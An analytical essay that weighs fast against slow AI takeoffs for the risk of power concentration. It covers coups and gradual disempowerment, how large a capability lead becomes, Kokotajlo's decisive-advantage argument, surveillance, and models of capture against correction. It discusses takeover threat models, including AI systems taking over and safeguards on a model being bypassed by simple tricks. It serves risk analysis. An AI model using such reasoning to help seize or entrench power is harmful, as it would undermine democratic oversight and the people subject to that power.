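Even if both kinds of takeoff carried a 22% risk, a slow one could be preferable, because seizure might be worse than gradual concentration. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson says coups are more concerning because they would concentrate power more extremely. A gradual process might leave power with many owners, executives and officials, while a coup could leave it with one person, especially if that person later replaced everyone who had helped.

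The kind of person in charge may differ as well. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that people who seize power may be more likely than others to be sadistic or lack empathy. Someone who became powerful by owning the right shares would not have been selected in this way. Her profile gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power that murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

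According to Qureshi's summary of the interview, Hadshar thinks gradual concentration of power could be just as dangerous as a deliberate power grab. Hadshar pointed out that rich countries already let people in poor countries starve, although preventing it would cost them little. If people could no longer earn a living, many might starve without anyone having planned it. Conversely, 80,000 Hours mentions the argument that a dictator might treat people better than expected, because a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to torture opponents or censor the press. It doesn't find this argument very convincing.

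It is harder to judge which outcome would last longer. Davidson argues that people can study gradual problems as they appear and respond with the help of powerful AI, whereas by the time a coup is apparent it may be too late. This is a good reason to think that gradual concentration is easier to stop partway, but a weaker reason to think that anyone could undo it afterwards.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is much more pessimistic about the gradual route. It argues that companies and states that control AI infrastructure gain advantages that keep growing, and that the resulting concentration of power will be "nearly impossible to reverse once established". If people needed AI for almost everything and a handful of companies controlled access to it, even a government hostile to those companies might be unable to do without them. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues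 that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment should explain why the means of correcting it would fail. A large advantage today isn't enough to show that it would be permanent, because companies and governments have lost large advantages before.

Past dictatorships help to identify what would have to fail for concentrated power to last. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Chile's 1973 coup as a precedent for a sudden takeover. The coup ended 46 years of democratic rule and led to a military dictatorship in which thousands of people died, but the dictatorship ended after 17 years. Davidson told AXRP about a case in Ghana in which military rulers returned power to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with how they ran the country. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union, in Hadshar's account, lost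 out to rivals that organised their societies differently.

AI could weaken each of these limits. Rulers facing strikes or refusals could give the work to machines. A dictator would still die, but AI systems might go on pursuing the dictator's goals. A regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign rivals to fear. Even if several regimes remained, they might use AI to enforce a permanent agreement not to interfere with one another, though nobody knows whether this will be technically possible. Hadshar is sceptical of claims that any regime would last forever, but she says extreme concentration would be worth preventing even if it lasted only ten or a hundred years.

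Most of these changes would help powerful people stay in power however they had gained it. The main difference may be who remains outside their control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that if coup leaders held only one country, foreign powers could prevent them from making their rule permanent. Gradual concentration might affect most rich countries at once, leaving no freer country to compete with them. But if owners still competed with one another, ordinary people might have some room to bargain. The case that coups would concentrate power further is therefore stronger than the case that the concentration would last longer.

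Both questions affect how heavily to weigh each outcome. Suppose gradual concentration is half as bad as a seizure of power, with weights of 0.5 and 1.

expected harm = chance of seizure × 1 + chance of gradual concentration × its weight

The original table gives an expected harm of 0.20 + (0.02 × 0.5), or 0.21, for a fast takeoff and 0.04 + (0.18 × 0.5), or 0.13, for a slow one. The slow takeoff's expected harm is therefore a little over 60% of the fast one's. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the expected harm is 0.22 for both takeoffs.

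| Weight of gradual concentration | Expected harm if fast | Expected harm if slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.205 | 0.085 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

More generally, a slow takeoff causes less expected harm than a fast one whenever the offset share multiplied by the weight of gradual concentration is below 1. This can be true even if a slow takeoff makes concentration more likely. In the earlier example with an offset share of 1.5, total risk rises from 22% in a fast takeoff to 30% in a slow one. With a weight of 0.5, expected harm still falls, from 0.21 to 0.17.

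The weight has to reflect how long each outcome would last as well as how bad each year would be. Suppose gradual concentration is half as bad per year as rule after a seizure, but lasts 200 years on average instead of 50. Gradual concentration then does twice as much harm overall, so its weight is 2. Expected harm becomes 0.24 in a fast takeoff and 0.40 in a slow one. Someone who prefers a slow takeoff because dictators are cruel would have to change their mind if they accepted those durations.

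## Whether takeoff speed decides how large a lead becomes

All these comparisons assume that seizing power is much harder in a slow takeoff. In the invented table, the chance of a seizure was 20% in a fast takeoff and 4% in a slow one. Most of that difference depends on the idea that a lead of a few months gives a company or country a much bigger advantage over its rivals when AI improves quickly. If that is wrong, slowing AI down would do less to prevent a seizure of power.

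### From months to capability

A follower three months behind has the AI that the leader had three months ago, so the gap between them is the progress the leader has made since then.

capability gap = lead in time × average pace of progress during that time

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining scores from many benchmarks into one scale, can be used to estimate how large a lead is at different rates of progress. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. At that pace, a three-month lead equals 3.5 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released seven weeks apart in spring 2026. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so the same lead would have equaled 1.5 points.

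If three years of progress took four months, progress would be nine times faster and a three-month lead would be worth 31.5 points. That is almost the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out three years later. Nobody knows how many points would make a lead decisive, but a rival with GPT-4 would be worse off than one with a month-old model.

### A lead has to last long enough to use

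The gap shrinks again when the leader slows down. For example, the leader might progress nine times faster for four months and then return to its old pace, while a rival follows the same path three months later.

| Months since the leader sped up | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in index points | 3.5 | 12.8 | 22.2 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 22.2 | 12.8 | 3.5 |

The gap stays above 20 points for only about three and a half months. If the leader's AI hit a ceiling in month 4, the rival would catch up in month 7. A leader that needed a year to build an army of robots would therefore lose its advantage before the robots were ready, unless it could sabotage the rival. A leader that only needed to break into other people's computers might finish within days.

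Anthropic has already had a lead of this kind in cyberattack capabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's account. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities. Simple tricks defeated its safeguards at least 64% of the time. Anthropic's short lead was long enough for a great deal of defensive work, and an owner with worse intentions could have spent the same months on attacks.

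### Kokotajlo's argument about slow takeoffs

A slow takeoff might also produce a decisive lead if a long head start made up for the slower pace. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that this was fairly likely. He put the chance that a single project would become able to take over the world at 30% or more, even if AI progress resembled a much faster Industrial Revolution, as Paul Christiano expected. Kokotajlo mainly feared that the leading project's AI would take over, and didn't expect a human group to do so.

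Kokotajlo's evidence was how much military advantage thirty years of progress had given since industrialisation began. He used chess ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. At sea, one new ship in 1860 could have beaten all the ships of the best 1850 fleets together. Kokotajlo said he was not a historian. The German example is weaker than the naval one, because tanks sent back to 1910 might soon have run out of fuel and spare parts.

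He also had to explain how one project could stay months or years ahead when the rest of the world would make far more discoveries. In his model, each project either publishes a discovery or hoards it. Everyone can use published discoveries, but only the project that made a hoarded discovery can use it. The project with the largest hoard is therefore ahead of the others, even if it makes only a small fraction of the world's discoveries.

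Hoarded technology can leak, as it did when spies and entrepreneurs smuggled early industrial technology out of Britain despite laws against it. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could protect its technology better, because it has much less to guard than a whole economy and needs to guard it for a much shorter time. He also expected spying to speed up much less than research, since it would still depend on people working their way into organisations. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union made its first bomb four years after the United States did.

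Kokotajlo imagined that the leading companies would at some point keep their discoveries to themselves and rely on funding from investors or governments. The front-runner's lead might narrow from a year to six months, which he said would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But he assumed progress would be 10 to 100 times faster, which makes six months equivalent to 5 to 50 years. Six months would match a thirty-year lead only if progress were at least 60 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution.

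### Why he withdrew it

That slip mattered less than an error he later found himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader has hoarded 300 ideas and everyone is gaining 100 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone then starts gaining 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000.

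Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents projects that each make all their own progress. Discoveries anyone can use are like a wind blowing on both cars. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance hardly grows, and at the higher speed the second car covers it in much less than three seconds.

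Likewise, a ninefold speed-up turns a three-month lead into 31.5 points on the index only if the follower stays three months behind.

| Pace of progress | Lead in time | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 3 months | 3.5 points |
| Nine times faster, through each project's own work | 3 months | 31.5 points |
| Nine times faster, through advances everyone shares | About 10 days | 3.5 points |

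How large a lead becomes depends as much on whether the extra speed comes from inside the leading project as on the speed itself. Better chips on open sale and published research help every project, while a company's own AI researchers, working on methods it keeps secret, help only that company. Progress in a software-driven intelligence explosion would be mostly private in this way, so the worry about fast takeoffs remains despite Kokotajlo's retraction. His case for decisive leads in slow takeoffs is much weaker, because a slow takeoff spread over many projects would consist largely of progress that others can use.

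Kokotajlo still believed that a thirty-year lead had been decisive since the Industrial Revolution, and he thought a slow takeoff could be lopsided. He wrote that if a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive lead. One reader suggested that secrets would be easier to keep if technology sped up and spying didn't. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

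Kokotajlo also found that he and Christiano disagreed less than he had thought. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and doubted only that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He pictured a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some "skullduggery", without fighting it. If that is possible, the company's lead over the government's ability to notice and resist matters more than its lead over other AI companies. The lead over the government could grow even in a slow takeoff, if the government adopted AI much later than the company did.

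### Outgrowing the world

Sustained growth can also make one country dominant without any sudden jump. Suppose a country that produces a quarter of the world's output grows faster than everyone else for a long time. Each year its size relative to the rest changes by a fixed factor:

yearly change in relative size = (1 + leader's growth rate) / (1 + others' growth rate)

| Leader's growth | Others' growth | Years until the leader has half of world output | Years until it has 90% |
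|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 |
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 30% | 20% | 14 | 41 |
| 30% | 30% | Never | Never |

Growth of 30% a year would be extraordinary, but the leading country's output would not leap ahead in any single year. The country would gradually end up with most of the world's factories, and presumably most of its weapons. How long this takes depends on the difference between its growth rate and everyone else's. If everyone else grows at 20% instead of 3%, the leader needs nearly three times as long.

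The gap can widen even if others copy the leader exactly, as long as growth keeps accelerating. An economy that is one year ahead of an otherwise identical rival is about 3.5% larger if both double every twenty years, twice as large if both double every year, and sixteen times as large if both double every three months. The rival closes the gap again when growth slows. A faster takeoff therefore turns the same head start into a larger economic lead, just as it does for a lead in capability.

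Several things could stop a country from outgrowing the rest of the world. Other countries could copy its technology, as they copied Britain's. It might need foreign minerals and machines, and its suppliers could charge more for them or refuse to sell. It could run short of land or energy at home. Nuclear-armed rivals could still deter it, however small their economies, as long as their missiles could reach it. A company's own government can also tax it, break it up or nationalise it, at least while the government is stronger than the company.

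Other countries could also form an alliance and keep their discoveries from the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder in AI research than in ordinary trade, because so much of the research depends on a few talented people talking to each other. He added that an alliance able to keep its secrets would in effect be another project, which might gain the decisive lead itself. Whether that would be any better depends on whether the alliance's members could check one another.

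Most of these obstacles take time to have an effect, and a country growing at 10% a year would give its rivals decades to respond. If it grew at 30% while the others stayed at 3%, they would have about five years before its economy matched all of theirs combined. So a country could gain a decisive lead by outgrowing the world even in a takeoff too slow to be called explosive, but this becomes less likely the slower the takeoff is.

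### How close the followers are now

The leading companies were close together in October 2026, judging by the models they had released. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in joint first place on the index at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. That three-point gap is less than three months of progress at the usual pace.

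Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and two days later Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it had scored 174. Five points is about four months of progress at the usual pace. But a new record tends to exaggerate the lead, because the leader has just released a model and its rivals are about to release their next ones.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so nobody has to be further behind the leaders than the best open-weight model is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that reached each open model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.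 Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the lag of the best open model grows by a day every day until someone releases a better one. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in 2025, so there is no clear trend.

Epoch AI's figures are similar. Its collection *Open-weight models* includes a study from October 2025 that found an average lag of about three months, and one from May 2026 that found four. The later study also found that open models were 8 index points behind in capability, although a four-month lag at the average pace of 14 points a year would amount to only 4.7 points. The best closed models improve in jumps, so an open model can match the best closed model from four months ago and still be far below the newest one. Multiplying a time lag by the average pace therefore gives,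 at best, a rough estimate of the capability gap.

The lag also depends on the skill and the test.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and applies to GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a somewhat smaller gap for two earlier open models, which performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An online analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public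 and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the lag on private tests is probably closer to the true gap.

A follower half a year behind may still be dangerous. In an Epoch AI experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. A leader would have to worry about retaliation from rivals with tools like that, even if its own tools were much better.

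Countries are further apart in computing power than in the quality of their models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If the two countries had equally good software and each devoted the same share of its chips to its best model, this sevenfold advantage would put the United States about ten months ahead, because effective compute has been growing tenfold a year. China's best open model is only about three months behind by Raschka's measure, so Chinese companies seem to make up for part of their chip shortage with good software, whether borrowed or their own.

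Keeping up with the leaders may get harder once AI does most of the research, because a leader with seven times as many chips would then have seven times as many researchers. Followers also benefit today from using and studying the leaders' released models, which they couldn't do if the leaders kept their best ones private. The small gaps of 2026 are therefore good evidence about a world with many human researchers and frequent releases, but weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion.

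### How fast the leaders are moving

Progress seems to have sped up in the past year. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, gives a score of about 168 for early November, with a 90% prediction interval that reaches about 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but say it is a single data point.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides stronger evidence, drawing on data that Anthropic doesn't publish. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before, and that AI doing research was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Mowshowitz's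 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Cotra argues that to double the overall pace of AI progress, AI must multiply research labor by much more than two. Some of that progress comes from more chips, which AI hasn't sped up, so software has to improve two to three times as fast. Software progress needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research labor has to rise by the square of the software speedup, which is 4 to 9 times. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, which brings Cotra's guess to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. The estimate depends heavily on assuming that labor and computing power matter equally, which nobody has established.

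At double the pace, a three-month lead is worth 7 points on Epoch AI's index instead of 3.5. Yet Anthropic's acceleration had only brought it level with OpenAI by October 2026, after it started the year roughly three points behind. Its best released model gained about 22 points in that year, compared with about 13 the year before. OpenAI's gained about 19, compared with about 14. OpenAI was either automating its own research too or benefiting from advances that both companies shared, and we can't tell which from these scores.

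### What released models leave out

All the comparisons between companies use models that the public can buy or download. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. How much this matters depends on how long each company waits before releasing a model:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Suppose a follower releases a model that matches the leader's three months after the leader does. If the leader tests its models for four months before release and the follower tests for only one, the follower is actually six months behind. If both test for the same length of time, the gap between releases equals the actual gap. A leader that stopped releasing its best models would seem to be losing its lead even if the lead was growing.

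Outside evaluators can get around this only if companies let them in and let them publish. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Protecting such information is reasonable for a company, but it is also hoarding in Kokotajlo's sense, and it suggests that Anthropic thinks some of its recent speed comes from methods its rivals don't have. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

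The most useful evidence would be the dates when leading companies' internal models reached the same scores, both before and after progress sped up. Suppose one company was three months behind another, and the pace then doubled for both. If it was still three months behind a year later, the capability gap would have doubled, and faster takeoffs would produce larger leads. If it was only six weeks behind, the gap would be the same as before, and speed would matter much less than most people who fear a fast takeoff assume. An evaluator with access to both companies could publish the lag from before and after the speedup without revealing research secrets.

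Even that would not show how large a gap has to be before it is decisive. Evaluators could test part of this by having the leader's newest model attack computer systems that a model from six months earlier had helped secure. If the newer model nearly always got in, a six-month lead would already be dangerous at today's pace. If it usually failed, a company would need a longer lead or much faster progress before it could disarm its rivals through cyberattacks.

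## Whether slower change favours resistance or capture

A slower takeoff may shrink the leader's advantage, but it also gives power more years to concentrate gradually. How much of the benefit this cancels depends on who uses those years better. Governments, employers and AI companies could use them to stop needing anyone else's consent. Slow progress would then itself make gradual concentration more likely, as active substitution requires. But voters, courts and unions could also use the time to put lasting limits on power, and then slower progress might lower the risk of both sudden and gradual concentration.

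### Who gains from extra time

The case for resistance rests on Davidson's point that people can study a gradual loss of influence while it happens and use powerful AI to respond. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he suggests, for example, that giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests might solve many of the problems of overseeing an automated government. He concludes that most work on gradual risks can wait, while work on coups is urgent.

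Davidson adds that if everyone were losing power, they would all have an extremely strong incentive to stop it. That is less reassuring if a few people are gaining power, which he considers much more likely. The losers would far outnumber the winners, but they would have to organise millions of people, while the winners might need to organise only a few dozen.

The case for capture starts with the size of each step. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) presents a formal model of an autocrat who takes office and inherits the previous government's rules for using AI. The rules block openly illegal acts, so the autocrat looks for changes that pass every check but weaken democracy when added together. Each attempt has some chance of passing while doing damage, and some chance of lasting long enough to matter. If the attempts are independent,

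chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − chance of passing × chance of lasting)^attempts

As an invented example, suppose a harmful proposal has a 10% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 20% chance of lasting. A single attempt then has a 2% chance of success, but fifty independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. One success is a long way from capture, but the autocrat can keep trying. In the model, more detailed rules can also make things worse. They make the government easier to audit, but they also help a successor work out what will pass.

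Reversing a step also gets harder as people come to depend on it. A tax office that replaced its clerks with AI in 2030 could probably rehire them in 2031. By 2045 the clerks would have retired, and there might be nobody else who knew how to do the work.

People who are gaining power can also make the problem harder to see. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that government censorship of the media had worsened in 32 of the 44 countries that were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025. Censorship was the most common tactic, followed by repression of civil society. So gradual harm is easy to study only while researchers and journalists are free to study it.

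Even in a free society, people may not want to know about the risks of AI. In a scenario that Davidson wrote to test his own view, most people choose AI systems that play down the danger. They ignore rigorous studies of those systems and treat warnings as attacks on their status. His scenario is about all humans losing out to AI, but people could dismiss warnings about a few powerful humans in the same way.

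### A race between capture and correction

A simple model illustrates the effect of extra time when both sides can use it. Let c be the yearly chance that a small group gains irreversible control, and r the yearly chance of a correction that permanently prevents this. Whichever happens first rules out the other.

P(capture by year T) = c/(c + r) × (1 − e^(−(c + r)T))

The first part is the share of cases that end in capture if the race runs until every case is settled. The second is the chance that either side has won by year T. With c at 4% and r at 6%, capture eventually wins in 40% of cases, but the chance that it has won by year T rises towards 40% only gradually.

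| Years | Captured | Corrected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 11% | 82% |
| 10 | 25% | 38% | 37% |
| 30 | 38% | 57% | 5% |

Stretching the period from two years to ten therefore raises the risk of capture from 7% to 25%, even though correction is more likely than capture in any given year. Better institutions reduce the risk, but perhaps by less than one might hope. If r rises to 16%, the ten-year risk is still 17%. To reduce it to 7%, r would have to rise to about 51%, more than eight times its original value. Cutting c from 4% to 1% would have about the same effect.

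The 7% doesn't show that a two-year takeoff is safe. In 82% of cases nothing has been settled by the end of the takeoff, and AI may already be able to replace most workers and soldiers. If c jumped at that point, the fast takeoff would have postponed the danger by only a couple of years.

The yearly chances of capture and correction in these figures are also the same for a ten-year takeoff as for a two-year one. If both takeoffs cover the same AI progress, each year of the slower one contains a fifth as much of it. The yearly chances might then be lower too, depending on whether they are tied to the amount of AI progress or to the passage of time.

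| What slows down fivefold along with AI | Yearly chance of capture | Yearly chance of correction | Captured after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | 6% | 25% |
| Only capture | 0.8% | 6% | 6% |
| Only correction | 4% | 1.2% | 31% |
| Both | 0.8% | 1.2% | 7% |

If capture and resistance slow down equally, ten slow years carry the same risk of capture as two fast ones. If only capture slows down, the risk over those ten years falls slightly, to 6%. But if the same yearly chances continued until every case was settled, capture would be the outcome in only 12% of cases instead of 40%.

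The disagreement is probably best stated as whether slower AI progress favours resistance or capture. Elections, court cases and new laws take about as long however fast AI advances, which suggests that slower progress would help resistance. But it would also give fortunes more time to grow and governments more time to appoint judges. Resistance that relied on better AI, as Davidson hopes it will, would slow down too.

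In the model, c and r are continuous rates, which are close to yearly chances only when they are small. The model also makes several assumptions that may be wrong. It keeps c and r constant, although dependence might lower r over time and public alarm might raise it. It treats both outcomes as final, leaves out sudden seizures of power, and treats the world as one country. Some of these assumptions can be checked against the history of democracies in decline.

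### How often countries recover

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, tracks democracy around the world. In a January 2025 policy brief, its researchers Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg counted 99 episodes since 1900 in which a democracy started to become substantially less democratic. Democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 episodes since 1994 whose outcome they knew, but it later returned after 54% of those breakdowns. Including the eight episodes without a breakdown, about three in five of the 49 ended with a democracy in place.

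The invented rates of 6% and 4% give the same split in the long run only by coincidence, because a country that hasn't recovered yet may still recover. The episodes were also much milder than extreme power concentration, since each took place in a single country whose rulers still needed workers, soldiers and foreign trade.

The timing of the recoveries may be more informative than their number. Nord and Lindberg found that in successful cases, the decline stopped after about four years on average and had been reversed after about six, roughly one electoral cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy had returned to its earlier level after an episode lasting more than ten years. If r stays at 6% for ten years and then falls to zero, the thirty-year risk in the model rises from 38% to 46%.

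Part of this pattern may come from differences between countries. Those with strong courts and a united opposition tend to recover early, so most of the countries still in decline after ten years may be ones that never had much chance of recovering. The figures would then overstate how much the passage of time itself reduces the chance of recovery. But Carolina Plescia, a political scientist quoted in Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026*, says that damaged institutions make a decline much harder to reverse, and both explanations could be true.

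If the pattern carried over to AI, a takeoff of moderate speed might be safest. A two-year takeoff could end before voters had a chance to remove anyone. A six-year takeoff would include at least one national election in most democracies. A thirty-year takeoff would include many more, but if the decline began early, the best time to reverse it would have passed long before the end.

*Quantifying the ‘end of history’ through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) gives another reason to doubt that yearly rates are constant. It estimates how likely countries are to move between levels on a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy. Countries at either end almost always stay there from one year to the next. Those in the middle have only about a 78% chance of staying at the same level, and they are about as likely to become more democratic as less. By analogy, capture and correction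 may both be unlikely at first, become more likely as old institutions weaken, and become unlikely again once one side has won. The middle years would matter most, and a slow takeoff might contain more of them.

### Recoveries that don't last

The model also assumes that a correction is permanent, but recent history gives little support for that. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) looks at countries that went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back. Of those that recovered before 1994, about 82% kept their regained level of democracy for at least five years. Since then, only Mali and Malawi have done so, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

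Bianchi and colleagues blame this partly on what the previous rulers leave behind. Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, but the constitutional court it had filled with loyalists kept blocking the new government's attempts to free the media from political control. The new government could remove these loyalists slowly by following the rules, or quickly by breaking them, which would weaken the rule of law it was trying to restore. New leaders may also come to like the powers they have inherited. Zambia's president, Hakainde Hichilema, was once jailed by his predecessor on invented charges and promised democratic reform, but his government later stopped opposition parties from organising.

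AI could make both problems worse. A new government can identify a judge who is loyal to the old regime, but it might not be able to tell whether the AI systems running its ministries still favor that regime. An autocrat's surveillance network would also be just as useful to a successor.

If only one correction in ten lasted, r would fall from 6% to 0.6%. The risk of capture within ten years would rise only from 25% to 32%, but the eventual risk would be 87%. Corrections that don't last would therefore do most of their harm in very slow takeoffs.

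This may be too pessimistic, because a failed recovery doesn't always leave a country permanently worse off. Bianchi and colleagues use Sri Lanka as an example of failure. Its voters removed an increasingly authoritarian president in 2015 but elected his brother in 2019. The brother resigned in 2022 after an economic crisis and mass protests. According to Nord and colleagues, Sri Lanka has since reached the highest democracy score in its history. In the model's terms, the country was still undecided after its first correction failed, and people could try again because they could still bring down a government by protesting.

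### Surveillance, and the people who act on it

AI might prevent protests like these. The best evidence comes from China, where Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, compared records of local unrest with police purchases of facial recognition and found that police bought more of it in the three months after unrest.

Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it wouldn't show whether it worked. The researchers instead looked at how places responded to weather that usually makes protests more likely. This weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already built up more AI than in places where they had less. AI that local governments had bought for other purposes made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from policing and not from general prosperity or modern administration.

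Police forces that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer new staff, and a larger share of those hires worked at desks. This is early evidence that AI can reduce a government's dependence on people who might refuse its orders. Two years after winning a first contract that followed local unrest, a firm had also produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary customers. Repression therefore helped fund better AI, some of which could be used for more repression.

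Beraja and colleagues say they aren't claiming that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their study covers one type of AI in a state that was already authoritarian, and it measures local protests, which are far less threatening than a national uprising. The results make a higher c and a lower r more plausible, but they don't show by how much.

Other governments are buying similar tools. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a March 2026 study that found 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. The spending shows that governments want these systems, but not that the systems work.

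*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out that a system for identifying a regime's opponents can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag innocent people, which creates grievances and teaches citizens that obedience won't keep them safe. It can also miss real opponents, which gives the regime a false sense of security. Flagging innocent people is a severe problem when opponents are rare. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and watches 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are organising against the government. It will flag 990 of them, along with about 100,000 people who have done nothing.

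Someone then has to question or arrest these people. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that autocrats can now see far more but still rely on enforcers, who can shirk, disobey or change sides. This is a good argument about the present, but it would become much weaker if robots could make the arrests. Its value therefore depends on how long governments have good surveillance but still need human police. A slow takeoff might make that period longer. It is unclear whether this would favour resistance. People would have more time to act while the police could still refuse orders, but they would have to organise under close surveillance.

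Surveillance can also provoke the resistance it is meant to prevent. Nord and colleagues describe how the government of Mauritius censored the media and was caught wiretapping people before the 2024 election. Voters removed the government, and a year later the country was a democracy again. They could do this because the recordings had become public and an election could still remove those in power.

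### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey is one of the few attempts to ask experts whether institutions can keep up with AI. Respondents mostly expected them to fall behind. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that only 5% expect domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep pace, and 75% expect companies and other non-state groups to gain leverage over states. In the wider results, also published by Brandt and Segal, nearly 70% thought leading AI companies would gain the most leverage of any non-state group.

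The people who answered were knowledgeable but not a cross-section of experts. CFR recruited them by emailing its own members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes. A third of them answered only the first two sections, so they did not answer the questions about institutions. Among those who gave their details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Only 39% rated their knowledge of AI technology as four or five out of five.

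CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how well institutions would have kept pace by 2035, so the 5% is a forecast, not an assessment of institutions today. It also offered a middle answer, "neither lagging nor keeping pace", so the other 95% didn't all predict that institutions would lag.

Brandt and Segal list job losses, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture by AI companies as the respondents' top concerns. The question asked where the gap between institutions and AI was most likely to cause instability, and the only other specific answer it offered was courts that couldn't handle harm caused by AI. So the result shows that respondents were less worried about courts, but not that they would have thought of regulatory capture unprompted. Respondents who worried about instability also weren't necessarily predicting that a small group would take control.

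More than 70% of respondents thought that a serious AI accident would lead to more coherent international rules. Brandt and Segal call an accident the most likely trigger for change, but the survey asked what would follow an accident, not how likely one was. If governments act mainly after disasters, a gradual loss of influence with no single disaster might never prompt them to act. Respondents had less faith in public pressure, with 44% expecting large protests against AI to make governance more coherent and 35% expecting them to have little effect.

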